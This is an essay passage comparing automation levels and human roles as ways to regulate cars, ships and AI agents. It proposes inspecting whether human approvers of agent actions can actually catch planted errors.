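Levels are useful to regulators because they are short and companies already know them. A government can't negotiate a separate description for each of millions of cars, and more than 60% of new vehicles in China have advanced driver assistance, according to China Daily. Ships are few and expensive enough to approve case by case. Singapore can let companies choose the checkpoints because its framework is voluntary. But a police officer at a crash needs to find out quickly whether the driver was required to be watching.

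However, a role can also serve as the quick answer. "User in charge" is as short as "Level 3" and better describes what the person should have been doing. China's levels work as legal categories because they also correspond to different jobs for the driver. None of these rules requires a carmaker to sell a Level 3 car before a Level 4 one, so the law uses levels to sort systems rather than as stages of progress.

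People are also tempted to invent values between numbered levels, as carmakers did with "L2.9", and to apply the levels where they don't fit. Reavis hopes that levels will give insurers a common vocabulary for AI agents. Ship insurers already had a common vocabulary for autonomy, and West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* had to urge shipowners to use it carefully. It says that the degree of autonomy for most conventionally operated ships should be given as "Not applicable", and that a declaration should reflect how the ship actually operates.

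Roles also leave a loophole, because a company can name a supervisor who has no real chance to supervise. A carmaker shifts blame this way when it says the driver must watch the road, as does a vendor when it says the clerk must check every refund. Replacing levels with roles would do little to prevent this unless the law also set conditions for the role, such as enough time, training and power to intervene.

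AI agents are as numerous as cars and as varied as ships, so either approach would be hard to copy. The most workable rule would probably define a few fixed roles, such as approver or on-call supervisor, and require companies to record each workflow's limits and fallback. A small shop could choose from standard combinations, while a hospital or bank might need individual approval.

Inspectors could then test whether the person in a role can perform it. For a clerk who approves refunds, they could plant incorrect refunds in the queue, as the shop itself can. If the clerk stops only 14 in 100, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the regulator could treat the agent as working without approval, even if the shop has documented an approval step.
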